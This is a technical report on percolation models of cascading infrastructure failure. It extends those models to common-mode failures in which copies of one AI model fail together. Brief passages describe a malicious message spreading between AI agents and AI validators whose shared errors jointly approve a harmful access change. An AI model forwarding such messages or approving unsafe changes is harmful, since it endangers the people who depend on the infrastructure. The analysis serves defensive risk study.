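# When identical AI systems fail together: shared failures as the starting damage in cascade models

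## How cascade models work and where the first failures enter

In a cascading failure, the loss of some parts of a system makes other parts fail, which in turn makes more fail. Large blackouts are the usual example. When a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. Physicists and engineers study cascading failures with network models, which reduce a system to nodes, such as substations, routers or pumping stations, and links between them, such as power lines, cables or pipes. The modeller chooses which nodes fail first, applies a rule for how failure spreads, and counts the nodes that still work when the spread stops.

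Most of the research has focused on the spreading rule. For the first failures, modellers commonly assume that each node fails by chance, independently and with the same probability. This assumption describes transformers wearing out fairly well, but it is less suited to infrastructure that runs on artificial intelligence (AI), where many nodes may rely on copies of a single model. In this report, an AI instance is one running copy of an AI model that operates or supports one node. Instances of the same model share its flaws, so one bad update or hostile input can stop many of them together. Engineers call the failure of many components from one shared cause a common-mode failure. How much such a failure matters for a cascade depends on how the cascade model turns first failures into final losses.

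### One network losing nodes at random

The simplest model network is the random graph, or Erdős–Rényi network, which has a large number of nodes, and each pair is linked with the same small probability. The average number of links per node is the mean degree, k. With k = 4, about 80% of nodes have between two and six links, and about 1.8% have none.

The initial damage is the share of nodes that fail before any failure has spread. The remaining share is the surviving fraction, p, so the initial damage is 1 − p. When nodes fail, their links are lost too, and the network starts to break into clusters. As long as enough nodes survive, one cluster still holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the network is. This cluster is called the giant component, and only its nodes count as working in the models. Mathematicians call this process percolation, a name that comes from porous materials.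 *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the example of a stone lying in water, where the water reaches the core only if enough pores join up.

Treating the giant component as the working part is a strong simplification. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, trace it to the assumption that any system must at least stay globally connected to work. A town with its own generators might keep working after being cut off from the grid, but the models would still count it as failed. Artime, Grassia and colleagues also report that researchers disagree on how small the largest cluster must become before the system counts as failed, with common choices ranging from 1% to 80% of the original size.

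The size of the giant component follows from a short argument. Let S be the share of all original nodes that belong to it. A node belongs if it survived the initial damage, which has probability p, and if at least one of its links leads to another member. The number of such links varies from node to node around an average of kS, and in a random graph the chance of having none is e^(−kS). Hence

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

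S = 0 always solves this equation. To find when another solution exists, suppose that S is very small. The bracket is then close to kS, and the right-hand side is close to pkS. If pk is below 1, the right-hand side is smaller than S and there is no giant component. The critical threshold, the surviving fraction below which the giant component disappears, is therefore p_c = 1/k. Below it, each surviving node leads on average to fewer than one further survivor, so any path through the network soon ends.

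For k = 4 the threshold is 0.25, so three quarters of the nodes must fail before the giant component disappears. It shrinks gradually, and still holds about 40% of the original network when half the nodes have failed and about 9% when 70% have failed. Simulations by Li and colleagues on random graphs of 100,000 nodes with mean degree 4 agree with the theoretical curve.

Networks with a few very highly linked nodes, called hubs, withstand random failure even better. Callaway, Newman and colleagues found in *Network robustness and fragility* that more than 80% of nodes could fail without destroying the giant component in a network whose links were distributed roughly like the internet's. Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* that a connected cluster spanning the internet survives for arbitrarily large fractions of crashed nodes. Both results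 apply to random breakdown, not to deliberate removal of the hubs.

### Two networks that need each other

Infrastructures usually depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modeled this dependence, and much of the later literature extends their model. It has two networks, A and B, with links inside each as before. Every node in A also has one partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other. Networks whose nodes need partners in another network are called interdependent networks.

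In this model, a node works only if it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner also works.

1. A share 1 − p of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The loss breaks some surviving nodes in A off from A's giant component. They stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. B has now lost more nodes than it did at the start. Some of its survivors drop out of B's giant component and take their partners in A with them.
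4. A fragments further, and the damage passes back and forth until a round goes by in which nothing more breaks off.

What is left, if anything, is a set of nodes that hangs together in both networks at once, the mutual giant component.

Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, illustrate a cascade on maps of Italy's power grid and its communication network, with each server depending on the nearest power station. When one station fails, four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose contact with the main cluster, the stations that depend on them shut down, and further stations disconnect from the grid, until more than half of the system has failed. Italy had a nationwide blackout on 28 September 2003, but the maps show a run of the model rather than a reconstruction of that event.

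For two random graphs with the same mean degree k, the final state obeys an equation only slightly different from the first one. Let P be the share of nodes that still work at the end. A node must have survived the initial damage, it needs at least one link into the working core of its own network, and its partner needs at least one link into the core of the other. Each linking condition holds with probability 1 − e^(−kP). Because the wiring of A has nothing to do with the wiring of B, the probabilities multiply:

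P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The square changes how the system behaves when only a small core is left. In a single network, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to S, so a core of any size can survive as long as pk exceeds 1. In the coupled system, it shrinks with the square of P, so halving a small core reduces its ability to support itself to a quarter. Below a certain size, no core can survive, so the system cannot shrink to zero through ever smaller cores.

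The exact threshold comes from solving the equation for p, the surviving fraction needed to sustain a working share P: p = P/(1 − e^(−kP))². As P decreases from large values, the required p falls to a minimum and then rises again, so very small cores would need more survivors than larger ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(kP) = 1 + 2kP, whose positive solution is kP ≈ 1.2564. The minimum is therefore p_c ≈ 2.4554/k, the value Buldyrev and colleagues derived in their text (their abstract has 2.445, apparently a slip). At this threshold the working share is still 1.2564/k, but just below it the only solution is zero. In a single network, the required p keeps falling to 1/k as the core vanishes, so the working share declines smoothly.

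### A base case with numbers

Two fully interdependent random networks with mean degree 4 make a convenient base case. The threshold is 2.4554/4, or about 0.614, so the system collapses once the initial damage passes about 38.6%. Solving the two equations numerically gives these working shares:

| Initial damage | Single network, k = 4 | Two interdependent networks, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.980 | 0.957 |
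| 1% | 0.970 | 0.945 |
| 10% | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| 30% | 0.647 | 0.558 |
| just under 38.6% | 0.544 | 0.314 |
| 40% | 0.527 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.094 | 0 |

The final loss is one minus these figures. In the coupled system, it is 4.3% even when nothing has failed, because random wiring leaves a few nodes, or their partners, with no link to the rest. Estimates of the damage caused by a cascade should account for this baseline.

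With 10% of nodes gone, the coupled system works almost as well as the single network. The gap between them widens as the initial damage grows. Just short of the threshold, the coupled system still keeps 31% of its nodes, but slightly more initial damage causes it to lose them all.

The stage-by-stage recursion of Buldyrev and colleagues shows how differently the cascade runs on either side of the threshold. Applied to the base case, it gives the following working shares:

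| Stage of the cascade | 10% initial damage | 40% initial damage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial removal | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 1 (A fragments) | 0.873 | 0.527 |
| 2 (B fragments) | 0.843 | 0.434 |
| 3 (A again) | 0.839 | 0.391 |
| 4 (B again) | 0.838 | 0.364 |
| 8 | 0.838 | 0.298 |
| 12 | 0.838 | 0.221 |
| 14 | 0.838 | 0.114 |
| 15 | 0.838 | 0 |

At 10% damage the cascade is nearly over after four stages. At 40% it slows down in the middle, with only about one and a half percentage points lost per stage, and an observer at the eighth stage might well think the worst had passed. The core then drops below the size that can support itself and disappears within a few stages. The slow stretch gets longer closer to the threshold. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, call it a plateau and point out that an operator who intervened there could stop the collapse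 with few resources. However, the model doesn't specify how long a stage takes, so it can't be used to predict whether the plateau would last seconds or days.

Valdez and colleagues write that the model cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, because a failure inside a grid does not depend on global connectivity in the way the model requires. Grid operators may even split a grid into separate islands on purpose to stop a cascade, which would count as a loss in the model.

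The result also depends on the one-to-one pairing. Some servers have emergency power, so Havlin and colleagues also review cases where only some nodes need a partner. The collapse is still abrupt when 80% of nodes are dependent, but it is gradual, as in a single network, when only 10% are. Other changes to the base case can make the networks more fragile. *Percolation of a general network of networks* (Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2013) considers dependence that is not mutual, where node a needs node b but b needs some third node. Two fully dependent networks of that type collapse after the removal of a single node, however dense their links. The base case falls between these variants. Its 38.6% is specific to one model with one mean degree, and is useful for comparing kinds of initial damage but not as an estimate for an actual grid.

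Some physical evidence supports the mechanism. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, acknowledge that nobody could test the theory on infrastructure, because nobody can control infrastructure for an experiment. They describe a laboratory substitute made of two stacked superconducting networks, separated by a layer that conducts heat but not electricity. Each network alone lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed, but when the two were coupled through heat, both lost it abruptly and at the same temperature. This supports the claim that mutual dependence can turn a gradual transition into a sudden one, but it doesn't show whether power and water systems depend on each other in the required way.

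### The assumption that nodes fail independently

The discussion so far has treated p as given and the failed nodes as a random selection, which assumes that each node fails independently with the same probability. *Percolation Processes and Wireless Network Resilience to Degree-Dependent and Cascading Node Failures* (2009) states this assumption for its basic case, in which each node fails with a fixed probability "independently of other nodes". Similarly, in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) call statistical independence of the initiating outages a common assumption in estimates of blackout risk, and warn that outages with a common outside cause may violate it.

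One good reason theorists had for assuming that nodes fail independently is that it makes the size of the initial damage predictable. If each of 10,000 nodes fails with probability 1%, the share that fails will be 1%, give or take about a tenth of a percentage point. Buldyrev and colleagues note that such fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of nodes. In a large network they hardly matter, except very close to the threshold, where they determine whether the network survives or collapses in a particular run. A single number, p, can then represent the whole random process.

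Independent failures also leave a network that is simple to analyze. If each node in a random graph with mean degree k survives independently with probability p, the survivors form another random graph, with mean degree pk. The radio networks in the wireless-network paper likewise become sparser networks of the same type. A theorist can therefore apply one formula repeatedly as the cascade moves between A and B. At each stage, the nodes lost through A's fragmentation are random with respect to B's links, so the formula for random removal still holds.

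This assumption made exact solutions possible, and theorists have since relaxed parts of it while keeping the solutions exact. Callaway and colleagues solved the case in which a node's chance of failing depends on how many links it has. The nodes no longer need equal chances of failing, but their failures are still independent once their numbers of links are known. Li and colleagues use the term "dependent percolation" for models in which the state of one node may depend on the state of others. They report that network scientists use such models widely to study spreading and cascades, that is, what happens after the first failures.

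Two related papers study random damage to networks. *Controlling the uncertain response of real multiplex networks to random damage* (2018) observes that percolation theory has traditionally described a network's average response, although its applications always involve finite networks. *Fluctuations in percolation of sparse complex networks* (2017) compares pairs of random damage patterns, including similar ones, and computes how often a node ends up in the giant component under both. This measures how unpredictable the outcome is across different draws of the damage. A shared cause that makes many nodes fail or survive together within one draw is a further complication.

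The usual terms for initial damage do not clearly cover a fault shared by many nodes. Artime and colleagues describe a scheme in which random removal represents failures and errors, while targeted removal represents attacks that select nodes by their position or other features. A faulty software update is an error, so it would count as random removal, yet it can hit a large group of nodes at once, as an attack would.

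### Copies of one AI model

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how harmful behaviour spreads among AI agents built on large language models. It lists shared prompts and common model versions among the things that can make failures cluster, but keeps independent failures as a baseline. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) examines failures that pass from agent to agent. These are contagion and need to be treated differently from failures whose cause reaches every copy directly.

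Three quantities are enough to add a shared cause to the base case. Suppose a region has 1,000 substations and 1,000 pumping stations, paired so that each substation powers one pumping station and receives cooling water from it. Copies of one AI model run both stations in 400 of these pairs, and the other 600 pairs use unrelated control systems. The exposed share, g, is the share of all nodes that rely on the same AI model, here 0.4. The vendor then ships a faulty update. Staff at a quarter of the exposed pairs had postponed updates, so those pairs keep running, but both stations stop in the rest. The hit share, φ, is the share of exposed nodes that fail when the shared cause occurs, here 0.75. The initial damage is g × φ, or 30% of all nodes.

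In the base case, 55.8% of the region's stations would still be working at the end of the cascade, assuming the failed pairs are scattered at random over both networks. If nobody had postponed the update, φ would have been 1 and the initial damage 40%, which is past the threshold, so the model would predict a complete collapse.

The event probability, q, is the probability that the shared cause strikes in a given period, say 1% a year. It doesn't affect how much damage follows when the cause does strike. A vendor who tests updates more carefully lowers q without changing g × φ, while a utility that buys a second, different control system lowers g.

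The example's result depends on the same model running both stations in a pair at the same site. Suppose instead that the model runs 400 substations and 400 pumping stations chosen separately, and that the update stops 300 of each. The share of failed stations is still 30%, but many of them now belong to different pairs, and each of those also disables its healthy partner. Only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the pairs are intact after the initial failures, well below the 61.4% the system needs. Gao and colleagues damage their networks separately in this way, so p² replaces p in the equation for two fully interdependent networks. In the base case, the tolerable damage then falls from 38.6% of pairs to about 21.7% of the nodes in each network.

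The percolation equations still apply when the failures share a cause. They use the share of nodes lost and assume that the losses are unrelated to the wiring, so the result is the same whether 300 pairs failed for 300 separate reasons or for one. Independence between failures determined the share lost and also justified that assumption. With a shared cause, the size of the damage on a bad day depends on g and φ, and its location in the network depends on who bought the model.

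## Shared cause, mutual dependence and contagion

A group of failures counts as a common-mode failure only if the shared cause reaches each component directly and each component would have failed even if the others had kept working. When a faulty update stops 300 substations, each would have stopped even if the other 299 had kept running. If one power line's trip overloads its neighbour and the neighbour trips too, the failures are not common-mode, even though one event led to both, because the neighbour would have kept working if the first line had held.

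Common-mode failure is easy to confuse with mutual dependence, where components cannot work without each other, and with contagion, where failure passes from one component to another along a link, because all three can leave many copies down on the same day. An observer can tell them apart by checking what happens to the other copies when one instance crashes alone.

| Relation between the copies | One instance crashes alone | Example |
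|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | The others keep running | A vendor sends every copy a faulty update |
| Mutual dependence | All the others stop | An operator's safety rule switches off every copy once one has crashed |
| Contagion | Some of the others may fail | A compromised instance passes a malicious message to the instances it works with |

### How engineers model a shared cause

Nuclear engineers had good reason to study shared causes early, because reactor safety relies on spare components. If each of three pumps fails with probability 1%, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. A shared cause can make that far more likely. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions an incident in which 96 control rods failed to insert fully. The incident report suggested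 that oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed the reporter had missed a common cause.

The simplest remedy is the beta-factor model, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Let Q be the probability that a component fails in a given period. A fixed share β of this probability belongs to failures common to all components, and the rest belongs to failures of the single component:

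common failures: βQ; failures of one component alone: (1 − β)Q.

In the earlier example, each of the 400 exposed pairs of stations counts as one component because its two AI instances update together. If Q is 1% a year and β is 10%, all 400 pairs fail together with probability 0.1% a year, or about once in a thousand years. If failures were independent, the probability would be 0.01^400, or 10^(−800). The probability that any two given pairs both fail in the same year is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% that independence would give.

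The crash in the test has to be local because correlated failures are not evidence of dependence between copies. With these numbers, if all we know is that one pair failed this year, the chance that another given pair failed too is about 10.8%, because the shared event may have caused the first failure. But if a technician unplugs one pair, the chance for the other stays at 1%.

In the beta-factor model a shared event always stops every component. The Marshall–Olkin model, which the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, allows events of any reach. Shocks arrive at random times, and each type of shock is fatal to a particular set of components. Two instances need three types, one that stops only the first instance (with rate λ₁), one that stops only the second (λ₂) and one that stops both (λ₁₂). The probability that both instances are still running after time t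 is

e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂)t).

The online introduction *The Marshall Olkin distribution* explains that a component's failure rate is the sum of the rates of all shocks that hit it, so the first instance fails at rate λ₁ + λ₁₂. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.009 and λ₁₂ = 0.001 a year, each instance fails at a rate of 0.01 a year, essentially the same as in the beta-factor example.

This flexibility is useful for AI because a bad update may affect all copies of a model, a faulty plug-in may affect only the copies that use it, and a data-centre outage may affect the copies of several models hosted there. However, three components can form seven different sets, and 400 can form more than 10^120. No failure record could be long enough to estimate a rate for each set, so a modeller has to pick a handful of shocks and ignore the rest.

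The binomial failure rate model needs far fewer numbers. Atwood attributes it to William Vesely, who worked on nuclear risk at the Commission. Each component can fail alone at a constant rate, and shocks strike the whole group at a rate μ. When a shock strikes, each component fails with the same probability, independently of the others. That probability is the hit share φ. A shock to m components therefore stops exactly i of them with probability

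C(m, i) φ^i (1 − φ)^(m − i),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i components out of m. The failures are independent once the shock has struck, but not before, because the shock itself is common to all.

Atwood fitted this model to control-rod failures in boiling water reactors. The estimates of φ were about 0.8% or 1.9%, depending on the method, with an interval from 0.4% to 4.4%. So a shared cause can leave most of the components it reaches working, and even in an experienced industry the estimated hit share was uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Software copies may behave quite differently from control rods, since they do not wear at different speeds.

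A hit share of 2% leaves practically no chance of an event that disables 96 rods at once. Versions of the model with a lethal shock, which fails every component, fill this gap. In PTC's *Binomial Failure Rate Model*, a page from a software company's manual, the total failure probability of one component is

Q_total = Q₁ + φQ_SH + Q_LS.

Here Q₁ is the probability of failing alone, Q_SH of a non-lethal shock and Q_LS of a lethal one. The models translate into this report's quantities as follows, where λ, μ and ω are the shock rates per period.

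| Model | Exposed nodes, whose share is g | Hit share φ | Event probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-factor | All nodes in the group | 1 | βQ |
| Marshall–Olkin, one type of shock | All nodes that rely on the AI model | Exposed nodes in the shock's set, divided by all exposed nodes | 1 − e^(−λ) |
| Binomial failure rate, non-lethal shock | All nodes in the group | Each node's chance of failing in the shock | 1 − e^(−μ) |
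| Binomial failure rate, lethal shock | All nodes in the group | 1 | 1 − e^(−ω) |

Suppose that each of the 400 exposed pairs has a 0.5% chance a year of failing alone, and that each year there is a 0.4% chance of a non-lethal shock with φ = 0.75 and a 0.2% chance of a lethal shock. Each pair's total failure probability is then 0.5% + (0.75 × 0.4%) + 0.2%, or 1% a year. In an ordinary year, about two exposed pairs fail. The non-lethal shock stops about 300 pairs, or 30% of all nodes, and the lethal shock stops all 400. As with the faulty update in the earlier example, the base case keeps 55.8% of its nodes after the non-lethal shock and collapses after the lethal one.

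A beta-factor model with the same totals would have β = 50%, since half of each pair's failures come from shocks. It would treat every shock as lethal and predict a collapse about once in 200 years, instead of once in 500. Kelly and Hemphill also found the beta-factor method conservative when they compared estimation methods on simulated data meant to resemble sparse records from different plants. They found binomial failure rate estimators best for extremely small common-cause probabilities, but warned that the estimates can be too low when real failures deviate from the model.

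The example treats a pair as one component. If the two instances at a site updated separately, each with a 75% chance of stopping, both stations would keep running in only one exposed pair in sixteen. The shock would still stop 30% of all stations, but it would disable 37.5% of the pairs, and the base case would keep only about 39% of its nodes instead of 55.8%. A modeller therefore needs to know which instances fail as a unit, as well as the overall share of stations that stop.

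Incident records can also lead to overestimates of φ. A shock that stops only one copy looks like an ordinary crash, so people tend to recognise shared causes only when at least two copies fail. Atwood points out that the average share of failed components in these recognised incidents overstates φ. For an operator with three copies and a true φ of 20%, only about 10% of shocks stop two or more copies, and those shocks stop 69% of the copies on average. The operator would underestimate how often shared causes occur and overestimate how severe they usually are. Atwood's correction for three components, applied to these averages, recovers the 20%. In a group of hundreds of copies, nearly every shock stops several of them unless φ is tiny, so the bias is small.

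### Dependency groups in percolation

Network physicists have modeled joint failure by making nodes depend on each other. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks*, put two kinds of links into a single network. Connectivity links are the ordinary links that hold the giant component together. Dependency links tie nodes into pairs, and if either node fails, so does the other, however far apart they are in the network. Bashan, Parshani and Havlin (2011), in *Percolation in networks composed of connectivity and dependency links*, extended the pairs to dependency groups of any size. If any member fails, the whole group fails, including members that are still well connected.

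Their example is a set of companies with the same owner. If one company fails, the owner may be unable to finance the others, which then fail too. This counts as mutual dependence under the test because one failure can bring down the rest.

The cascade runs as it does between two interdependent networks, except that a node cut off from the giant component takes its whole group with it instead of one partner. For a random graph with mean degree k, in which every node belongs to a group of size s, the share P of nodes still working at the end satisfies

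P = p^s (1 − e^(−kP))^s.

A node keeps working only if all s members of its group survive the initial damage and each has at least one link into the working core. When s = 1, the equation is the same as for a single network. When s = 2, the bracket is squared, as in the equation for two interdependent networks, and larger groups raise the power further. Bashan and colleagues show that the collapse is abrupt for every fixed group size of two or more, and their simulations of networks with 50,000 nodes agree with the equation.

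For a mean degree of 4, their threshold formula gives these limits:

| Size of every dependency group | Initial damage at which the giant component disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 (no dependence) | 75%, after a gradual decline |
| 2 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 6 | Any damage at all |

In the last row, the failure of a single node brings down the entire network. Networks with more links can tolerate more damage, but Bashan and colleagues find that the tolerable damage falls quickly as group size increases, even in densely linked networks.

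Fewer dependent nodes make the network safer. Parshani and colleagues derive the share of nodes in dependency pairs above which the network collapses abruptly. With a mean degree of 4, that share is one half. Below this threshold, the giant component shrinks gradually to zero.

Bashan and colleagues also varied the sizes of the groups. In random graphs with a mean degree of 15, they drew group sizes from a bell curve around a mean of 4 and widened the curve while holding the mean fixed. The wider the spread, the more initial damage the network could take. A wider spread puts more nodes into large, fragile groups, but it puts just as many into small groups, and those nodes gain more than the others lose. If each node is still up with probability 0.9, a node in a group of four has all three partners up with probability 0.729. With half the nodes in groups of two and half in groups of six, the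 average probability is (0.9 + 0.590)/2, or 0.745. The benefit was weaker for means of 6 and 10. It also depends on taking the mean over nodes rather than over groups, so it does not support letting one vendor supply most of the network.

Nodes can be said to "fail together" even in a model where grouping them helps. In Wang, Zhou and Hu (2018), *Group percolation in interdependent networks*, members of a group share their connections, as phones do when one shares its internet access with the others. If each of three nodes has a 90% chance of its own link into the core, a dependency group, which needs all three links, keeps working with probability 73%. A group that shares connections needs only one link and keeps working with probability 99.9%. Wang and colleagues found that such groups made interdependent networks considerably more resilient, although their collapse was always abrupt.

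### Why copies of one model are not a dependency group

All instances of one AI model may fail together, but putting them into a single dependency group gives the right initial damage in a year with a lethal shock and is badly wrong in any other year.

Each of the 400 exposed pairs has a 0.5% chance a year of failing alone, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%. In the binomial failure rate model, such a crash removes one pair and perhaps a few neighbours from the network. If the 400 pairs formed a dependency group, the same crash would stop all of them and the base case would collapse, so the predicted chance of a collapse would be about 87% a year instead of 0.2%. A collapse would not even require a crash, because random wiring leaves about 4% of nodes cut off from the start, and the group would almost certainly include at least one of them.

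A common design does not make AI systems depend on each other. If one copy loses power, that does not stop a copy in another city from working. Bashan and colleagues' results are still relevant to the parts of AI-equipped infrastructure that do depend on each other, such as a substation and the pumping station that cools it.

However, operators' own rules can turn a shared cause into mutual dependence. If a utility suspends every copy of a model whenever one crashes, the copies form a dependency group. The rule would protect against a flaw that is about to strike the other copies, but it would also turn every local hardware fault into a loss of 40% of the nodes. Checking first whether the crash had a local cause would avoid most of these losses.

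### Three hard cases

Suppose all copies of a model use one licence key, which expires at midnight. Every copy stops, although no component has broken and no copy has affected another. If one copy had crashed the day before, the others would have carried on, so this is a common-mode failure. Its hit share is 1, unless some copies have a grace period. The event probability q is unusual because it is close to 0 on every day except the expiry date, and anyone who knew that date could have predicted the failure.

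Suppose identical copies of an AI system have to fetch permission from a licence server every hour. A modeller who leaves the server out of the network can treat its failure as an outside shock, with the copies it stops as the initial damage. If the server is a node in the network, its failure spreads to the copies along links, so those losses belong to the cascade. Both descriptions can be correct, but counting the same losses in both places would be an error. The server and the copies are not mutually dependent, because the crash of an ordinary copy doesn't affect the server.

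A malicious message that passes from agent to agent is a case of contagion, although the plain crash test suggests a shared cause. An instance that loses power sends nothing, so the others are unaffected. The test has to use the kind of failure in question. If one instance takes in the message and forwards it, some of the recipients may be compromised and forward it in turn. How far the message spreads depends on the branching ratio R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes.

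Identical copies also raise the chance of infection on each contact. If the message exploits a weakness of the model, every copy that receives it is likely to be infected, whereas many recipients in a mixed population would resist it. The message still has to pass from one copy to another. If an attacker sent the same text to all copies at once, the result would be a common-mode failure. If the attacker reaches some copies directly and the message then spreads to others, the first group is the initial damage and the second is part of what the cascade added.

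The hardest flaw for cascade models to handle is one that leaves instances running but making wrong decisions. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI validators that must approve changes to a computer system. An operator asks to extend an account's rights from reading to writing. Each validator responds in time, follows the voting rules and signs the correct message, and enough approve. Yet the change breaks the isolation the system was supposed to maintain. The validators may all have made the same error because they share a model, prompts, tools or sources of evidence.

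He and Yu distinguish this from a crash, where a participant stops responding, and from a Byzantine fault, where a participant may break the protocol in any way, such as by sending contradictory messages. They add that if the validators err in different directions, no proposal gets enough votes and the system stalls, which resembles an ordinary outage, but if they make the same error, the system approves a harmful change without any sign of trouble. They offer definitions, voting thresholds and a method for calibrating them, so they make a good case that the failure is possible, but not that it is frequent.

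By the crash test this is a shared cause, since a validator that loses power does not corrupt the others. But in percolation a node has either failed or is working, and all these instances would count as working. Suppose a flaw makes the AI instances at all 400 exposed substations report normal loads while the lines overheat. No node has stopped, so the initial damage is zero, and the base case keeps 95.7% of its nodes, the same as it would without the flaw.

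This leaves out both the harm at the substations and the effect on safeguards. Many backup systems take over when the main unit's regular signal stops. An instance that is wrong but still running keeps sending the signal, so the backup stays idle. Voting may not help either, because two copies with the same flaw will outvote a third system that is right.

Counting every faulty node as failed would be a crude fix. In the example, it would raise the initial damage from zero to as much as 40%. It could still understate the harm, because a substation under faulty control may issue commands that damage equipment an outage would have spared. A better model would need a third state for nodes that run but act wrongly, with its own rule for how they affect their neighbours.

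Percolation becomes useful again once staff discover the flaw and must decide how to remove it. Switching off all 400 exposed pairs at once would cause initial damage of 40%, and the base-case network would collapse. Switching off 100 pairs at a time, and restoring each batch under manual control before starting the next, would keep the initial damage at 10% and leave 83.8% of nodes working. However, the copies not yet switched off would stay in control for longer with a known flaw.

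## Why equal failure rates can produce very different losses

Suppose that in each of two regions, an AI-run pair of stations has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. In the first region, the pairs fail separately, for local reasons. In the second, a faulty update stops every pair in two years out of a hundred, and none fails in the other years. An engineer who studied a single pair could not tell the regions apart. Across a large network, however, separate failures average out, so about 2% of the first region's pairs fail each year, while the second region loses either all of its pairs or none.

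### How much the initial damage varies

Suppose each region has 10,000 pairs, where half contain copies of one model and the other half never fail. If failures are independent, the initial damage is close to 1% every year, as in the earlier example of 10,000 nodes. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is about 0.1 percentage points. With a million pairs, it would be about 0.01 percentage points.

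With a shared cause, the initial damage also averages 1%, but it is zero in 98 years out of 100 and 50% in the other two. The standard deviation is 7 percentage points whether the region has 100 pairs or a million.

The example assumes that the event stops every exposed pair. If the hit share φ is below 1, there is also some chance in which pairs stop once the event has struck. For N pairs, the variance of the initial damage (the square of the standard deviation) is then

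q(1 − q)(gφ)² + qgφ(1 − φ)/N.

The second term reflects chance variation among individual pairs and disappears as N grows. The first term reflects whether the event happens at all and does not depend on N. In a large network, the initial damage is therefore either almost nothing or g × φ, and adding more stations that run the same model does not make the larger damage less likely.

Even in a small region, independent failures practically never stop as many pairs as a shared failure does. With 100 pairs, 50 of them exposed, the base case's threshold is 39 failed pairs. The chance that independent failures stop at least 39 of the exposed pairs in one year is about 10^(−56), while the shared update has a 2% chance of stopping all 50.

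### Averaging the losses instead of the damage

Planners often want to know the expected loss, which is the probability-weighted average of the losses from all possible outcomes. When failures share a cause, a modeller has to run the cascade for each possible level of initial damage and then average the resulting losses. Putting the average damage into the cascade equation gives the right answer only if the damage hardly varies.

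Let W(d) be the share of the system that works after the cascade when the initial damage is d. The expected working share is then

independent failures: W(qgφ);
shared cause: (1 − q)W(0) + qW(gφ).

The base case is two interdependent networks with mean degree 4. In the two-region example, independent failures cause 1% initial damage, and about 94.5% of the system works every year. With the shared update, 95.7% works in 98 years out of 100. In the other two years, the initial damage is 50%, well above the threshold of 38.6%, and nothing works. The expected working share is 0.98 × 0.957, or about 0.938.

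The two expected values are close, at 0.945 and 0.938, but the shared update raises the chance of a total collapse from practically zero to 2% a year. Over 30 years, the region with the shared update has about a 45% chance of at least one collapse. A planner who compared only the expected values might overlook this risk. In most years, that region would also look slightly safer than the other because it has no failed pairs.

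Joint failure can also do less damage on average than independent failure. Suppose that copies of one model run 90% of the pairs, and that in an unprecedented heat wave each of those pairs has a 50% chance of shutting down. If the pairs fail independently, about 45% of all pairs stop, which is past the threshold, so the system collapses every time. If all copies react identically, either 90% of the pairs stop or none do. The system then collapses half the time and keeps 95.7% of its nodes the other half, for an expected working share of 0.478 instead of zero.

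How much these comparisons depend on the coupling can be checked with a more general equation. As Gao (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, reports, the working share of n interdependent random networks satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^n,

which becomes the single-network equation for n = 1 and the base case for n = 2. Solving it with k = 4 gives these expected working shares:

| Number of networks | 50% exposed, 2% rate: independent | 50% exposed, 2% rate: joint | 90% exposed, 50% rate: independent | 90% exposed, 50% rate: joint |
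|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.478 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0 | 0.464 |

In a single network, the faulty update still stops half the nodes, but about 40% of the network keeps working. With three networks, the threshold for collapse drops to about 22.8% initial damage, so a model that ran only a quarter of the sites could bring all three down.

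The same averaging works with more than two possible outcomes. In the earlier example that combined lone failures with a non-lethal and a lethal shock, averaging over the ordinary year and the two kinds of shock gives an expected working share of about 95.1%. Putting the average damage of 0.4% into the equation instead gives 95.2%, which is close to the expected share but does not show the collapse that happens about once in 500 years.

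### When joint failure raises the expected loss

Joint failure always raises the expected loss as long as the shared event itself leaves the base case above its threshold, because each further point of damage reduces the working share by more than the one before. Going from no damage to 10% lowers the working share by 12 percentage points, while going from 30% to just under 38.6% lowers it by 24. One year of heavy damage therefore does more harm than the same number of failures spread evenly over many years, which is an example of Jensen's inequality. A 10% chance of an event that stops 30% of the nodes leaves an expected 91.7% working, while independent failures at the same rate leave 92.2%.

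A second effect works in the opposite direction. Once an event is large enough to cause a collapse, further failures add no loss because the system has already lost everything. When an event stops 90% of the nodes, more than half of those failures make no difference to the outcome. If the same failures had been spread over other years, they would have done some harm in each.

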